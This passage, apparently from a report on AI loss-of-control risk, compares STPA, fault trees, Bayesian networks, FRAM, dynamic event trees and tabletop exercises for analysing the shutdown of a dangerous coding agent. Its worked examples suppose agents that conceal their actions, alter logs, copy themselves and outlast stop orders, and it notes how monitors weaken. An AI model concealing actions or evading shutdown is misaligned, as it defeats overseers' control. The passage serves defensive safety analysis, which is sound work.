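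*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the three studies. It models a coding agent at an unnamed AI developer, using public documents from several companies. In the model, either a software engineer or the safety team can give the command "kill instance". One listed cause of the safety team not giving it is that each controller assumes the other will deal with the problem. The table has no entries for this command in the column for commands stopped too soon or continued too long, presumably because an instance stays dead once killed. A pause has a duration, so the company in the running example would have to fill in that column.

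One of their constraints sets a minimum speed for the whole response. As written, it requires the "detection and intervention latency" to be shorter than the AI system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. The sensible reading is a comparison of two times:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time the system needs to do the harm

This can serve as a speed limit. With the running example's illustrative limits, the stop takes effect by minute 40. If an agent needs 3,000 requests to copy a database, as in the earlier throttling example, it must not be able to make more than 3,000 / 40 = 75 requests a minute. At 120 a minute, it would finish in 25 minutes, and the company would break the constraint even if everybody met their deadlines. Carlucci and colleagues add that when a system is too fast for its overseers, the developer should slow it down or hold back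 its outputs until the overseers catch up.

They also used two related methods. The first, STECA, checks whether a written plan for controlling a system is complete. The public documents mention an ability to pause or restrict a model but do not specify who may use it, although they do name an executive safety team that may approve an early internal deployment before an audit is finished. The developers may well have settled this internally without publishing it.

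The second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how small variations in ordinary work add up. For example, a company might switch to a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. The chance of detection could fall suddenly even though nothing had broken. Over a longer period, staff might delete alert rules that had never caught anything and grant more and more exceptions to the permission rules. Each change would look reasonable but weaken control. FRAM is meant for observing people at work, and the researchers had only documents, so they could not tell whether any of this is happening. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which may not be true of an agent that tries to avoid detection.

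Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees and event trees because, they argue, these trace accidents to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. The objection about triggering events is right for slow losses of control, where an analyst may find no first dangerous act from which to start the tree. The objection about individual parts is too strong, because a basic event in a fault tree can be anything an analyst thinks of, including an outdated list. But the method does little to help the analyst think of such causes.

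### Does STPA find more than a fault tree?

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, event trees and other older methods. They say it found everything the others did in every comparison, along with many more causes, and took much less time and money. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent evidence matters here.

There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss. Teikari, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research institute VTT, compared STPA with three older methods, including fault trees, and noted that in some systems it had found faults that the traditional methods had missed. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes an earlier comparison with ARP 4761, a standard process for assessing aircraft safety. In that comparison, STPA found hazards that ARP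 4761 had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Kim reports in lecture slides that Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis and more. Kim also describes an American missile defence system that had already been through the standard analyses. Two people spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that deployment had to wait six months for repairs.

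These are mostly case studies, and a second analysis of any system may find more hazards just because someone looked again. The 2016 paper found no earlier controlled experiment comparing STPA with fault trees for identifying software safety requirements. The reports agree on the kind of additional hazard STPA finds, which is some reason to believe them, but they give much less reason to believe that STPA never misses anything a fault tree would find.

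*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) gives results from a method that combines STPA with fault trees. Sandia National Laboratories, where Williams and Clark work, developed the method after research for the US electricity industry had found neither technique sufficient alone. The analyst uses STPA to list unsafe control actions, then adds them to a fault tree as basic events. For an imagined system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators, the ordinary fault tree had 36 minimal cut sets and the combined one had 256. Of these 256, 100 contained only unsafe commands from digital equipment, with no broken hardware.

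The increase from 36 to 256 cut sets may come from only ten new causes of loss for each steam generator. The top event requires the loss of both generators. If each could be lost through any of six hardware faults, there would be 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of causes. Adding ten unsafe commands for each generator would give 16 × 16 = 256, which matches the figures. Williams and Clark did not assign probabilities, so the example does not show how much risk the ordinary tree had missed. It did help them see where to direct security work, since 8 of the 18 digital components did not appear in any cut set.

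### The price of a longer list

In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, seven commands had 22 unsafe versions, and a language model generated about 250 scenarios that could lead to them. The researchers found this too detailed to use, so they used another copy of the model to group the scenarios into types. They report approximately 30 types, although their table has 35. A real service would have far more than seven commands.

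STPA also gives no probabilities, so an analyst can rank causes by how serious the resulting loss would be, but not by how often they will occur. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank theirs at all, because they had no operating data and did not want to imply false precision. A list of 250 unranked causes would do little to help the company in the running example choose between a new monitor and a new checker.

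The result also depends on who does the analysis. Analysts have to decide where the system ends, what counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different teams to identify different hazards. Fault trees have this problem too, though each tree at least starts from one agreed failure.

The effort can be modest. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If Google had known beforehand about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A company could begin with its most important order and the one loss it most wants to avoid.

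### When one condition affects several stages

STPA can reveal that two stages depend on the same thing but not how much this matters, which a *Bayesian network* can show. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each condition to whatever it makes more or less likely, and a probability for every combination of conditions.

Take the earlier example in which half of the dangerous agents conceal what they do, and the monitor misses 5% of open incidents and 35% of concealed ones. Suppose concealment also affects verification, so that after a stop order has worked, a copy survives unnoticed in 5% of open incidents and 30% of concealed ones. These illustrative figures average out to the usual numbers, and the company still contains about 60% of its incidents.

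The network becomes useful when evidence arrives. Before the page, the chance that the agent is hiding its actions is 50%. After the page it falls to 41%, because the monitor catches open incidents more often. Then an engineer discovers that somebody has altered the agent's log. If this happens in 40% of concealed incidents and 2% of open ones, the chance of concealment becomes:

(0.41 × 0.40) / (0.41 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93

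The chance that a copy survives unnoticed is now 0.93 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 28%. The event tree would still give 15%, the chance before anyone saw the log. The engineer therefore has good reason to search again, even if the checker reports that everything has stopped.

The analyst has to supply many more numbers. A stage that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 32 combinations. The arrows are also assumptions, and they can be hard to check, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out.

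If the analyst believes that two quantities rise and fall together but cannot say why, a *copula*, a formula that links separate probability distributions without assuming a cause, may be more suitable. The earlier simulation of the experts' estimates drew values for the four stages either independently or all from the same percentile, whereas a copula would allow partial dependence between them.

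### When order and time matter

A *dynamic fault tree* adds gates that depend on the order of events. The output of a *priority AND gate* occurs only if its inputs occur in a stated order, as the Bell engineers needed for their hot-water tank. A *spare gate* represents a backup that may fail while idle.

The emergency account proposed for the running example is a backup of this kind. Suppose its password silently stops working about once every two years, an invented rate. The chance of finding the account broken in an emergency is then about 21% if staff test it every year, about 10% if they test it every five months, and about 2% if they test it every month. At that rate, the company would need to test the account at least every five months to rely on the earlier figure of one failure in ten.

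In a *dynamic event tree*, a computer simulates the incident and creates a new branch whenever something could go more than one way, so the probabilities at each branch can depend on what has happened so far. This matters for an agent that copies itself, because an earlier order leaves fewer copies to find, while the time-reliability curve for the engineer's decision treats all orders before the deadline as equally good. If the number of copies doubles every 15 minutes, there are about 3 copies at minute 24 and 12 at minute 54. Responders who find each copy with probability 0.95 would find all of them 86% of the time at minute 24 and 54% of the time at minute 54. These figures are again illustrative.

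Such trees quickly become very large. The simulation also needs a model of how fast the agent acts and spreads. If nobody has tested that model against real agents, the detail in the results means little.

### Finding the steps that nobody wrote down

The methods so far require the analyst to describe the response, which is impossible when its stages are undefined. In a *tabletop exercise*, the people who would handle an incident talk through an imagined one together. A facilitator tells them what they would see, minute by minute, and asks what each of them would do.

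Mylius suggests using STPA scenarios for such exercises, and pausing the wrong region would make a good one. The facilitator could report at minute 12 that the east region is quiet and at minute 20 that the suspicious traffic has continued. Somebody might suggest calling the cloud company and find that nobody has its emergency number. Two people might each think that the other can pause the west region. An observer writes down every action missing from the procedure and every question nobody can answer. Each could become a new stage in the event tree or a new cause in a fault tree.

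The exercise should run in real time where possible, because people can say in ten seconds that they would check the logs, but checking them might take ten minutes. Someone who runs the machines every day should attend, to correct mistaken beliefs about how the service works. The exercise provides even less information about failure rates than a drill does.

### Choosing a method

Touzet and colleagues compare fault trees, event trees and STPA with several other methods. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, the analyst considers how each part could fail and what would follow. A *bow-tie* diagram places one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. For the running example, a bow-tie would add the reasons an agent starts to act dangerously, which the trees for shutdown leave out. Touzet and colleagues describe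 what each method is for and give an AI example of each, but they do not test the methods against one another.

They advise mapping the possible paths to harm with a structured method such as fault or event trees, then calculating with one that allows for dependence, such as a Bayesian network. This seems right for a shutdown too, with STPA or a tabletop exercise beforehand to find causes and stages that the first trees would omit. Few companies will need everything in the table below. A company that has never drawn an event tree should start with one, and turn to the other methods when it meets a problem that the tree handles badly.

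| Problem | Method | What the analyst gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stages are known and come in a fixed order. | event tree | the share of incidents that end well | each stage only works or fails |
| One stage fails and the company wants to know why. | fault tree | minimal cut sets and a probability | little help in thinking of new causes |
| Everything works as designed and the result is still unsafe. | STPA | unsafe commands and their causes | long lists without probabilities |
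| Controls weaken gradually through everyday work. | FRAM | ways in which small changes add up | requires observation of real work |
| One condition affects several stages. | Bayesian network | probabilities that change with the evidence | many numbers to estimate |
| The order of faults matters, or a backup can fail unused. | dynamic fault tree | a probability that allows for sequence and testing | failure rates over time, which may be unknown |
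| A delay changes what happens in later stages. | dynamic event tree | outcomes for different timings | needs a tested model of the agent |
| Nobody has written down all the steps. | tabletop exercise | missing steps, contacts and decisions | no failure rates |
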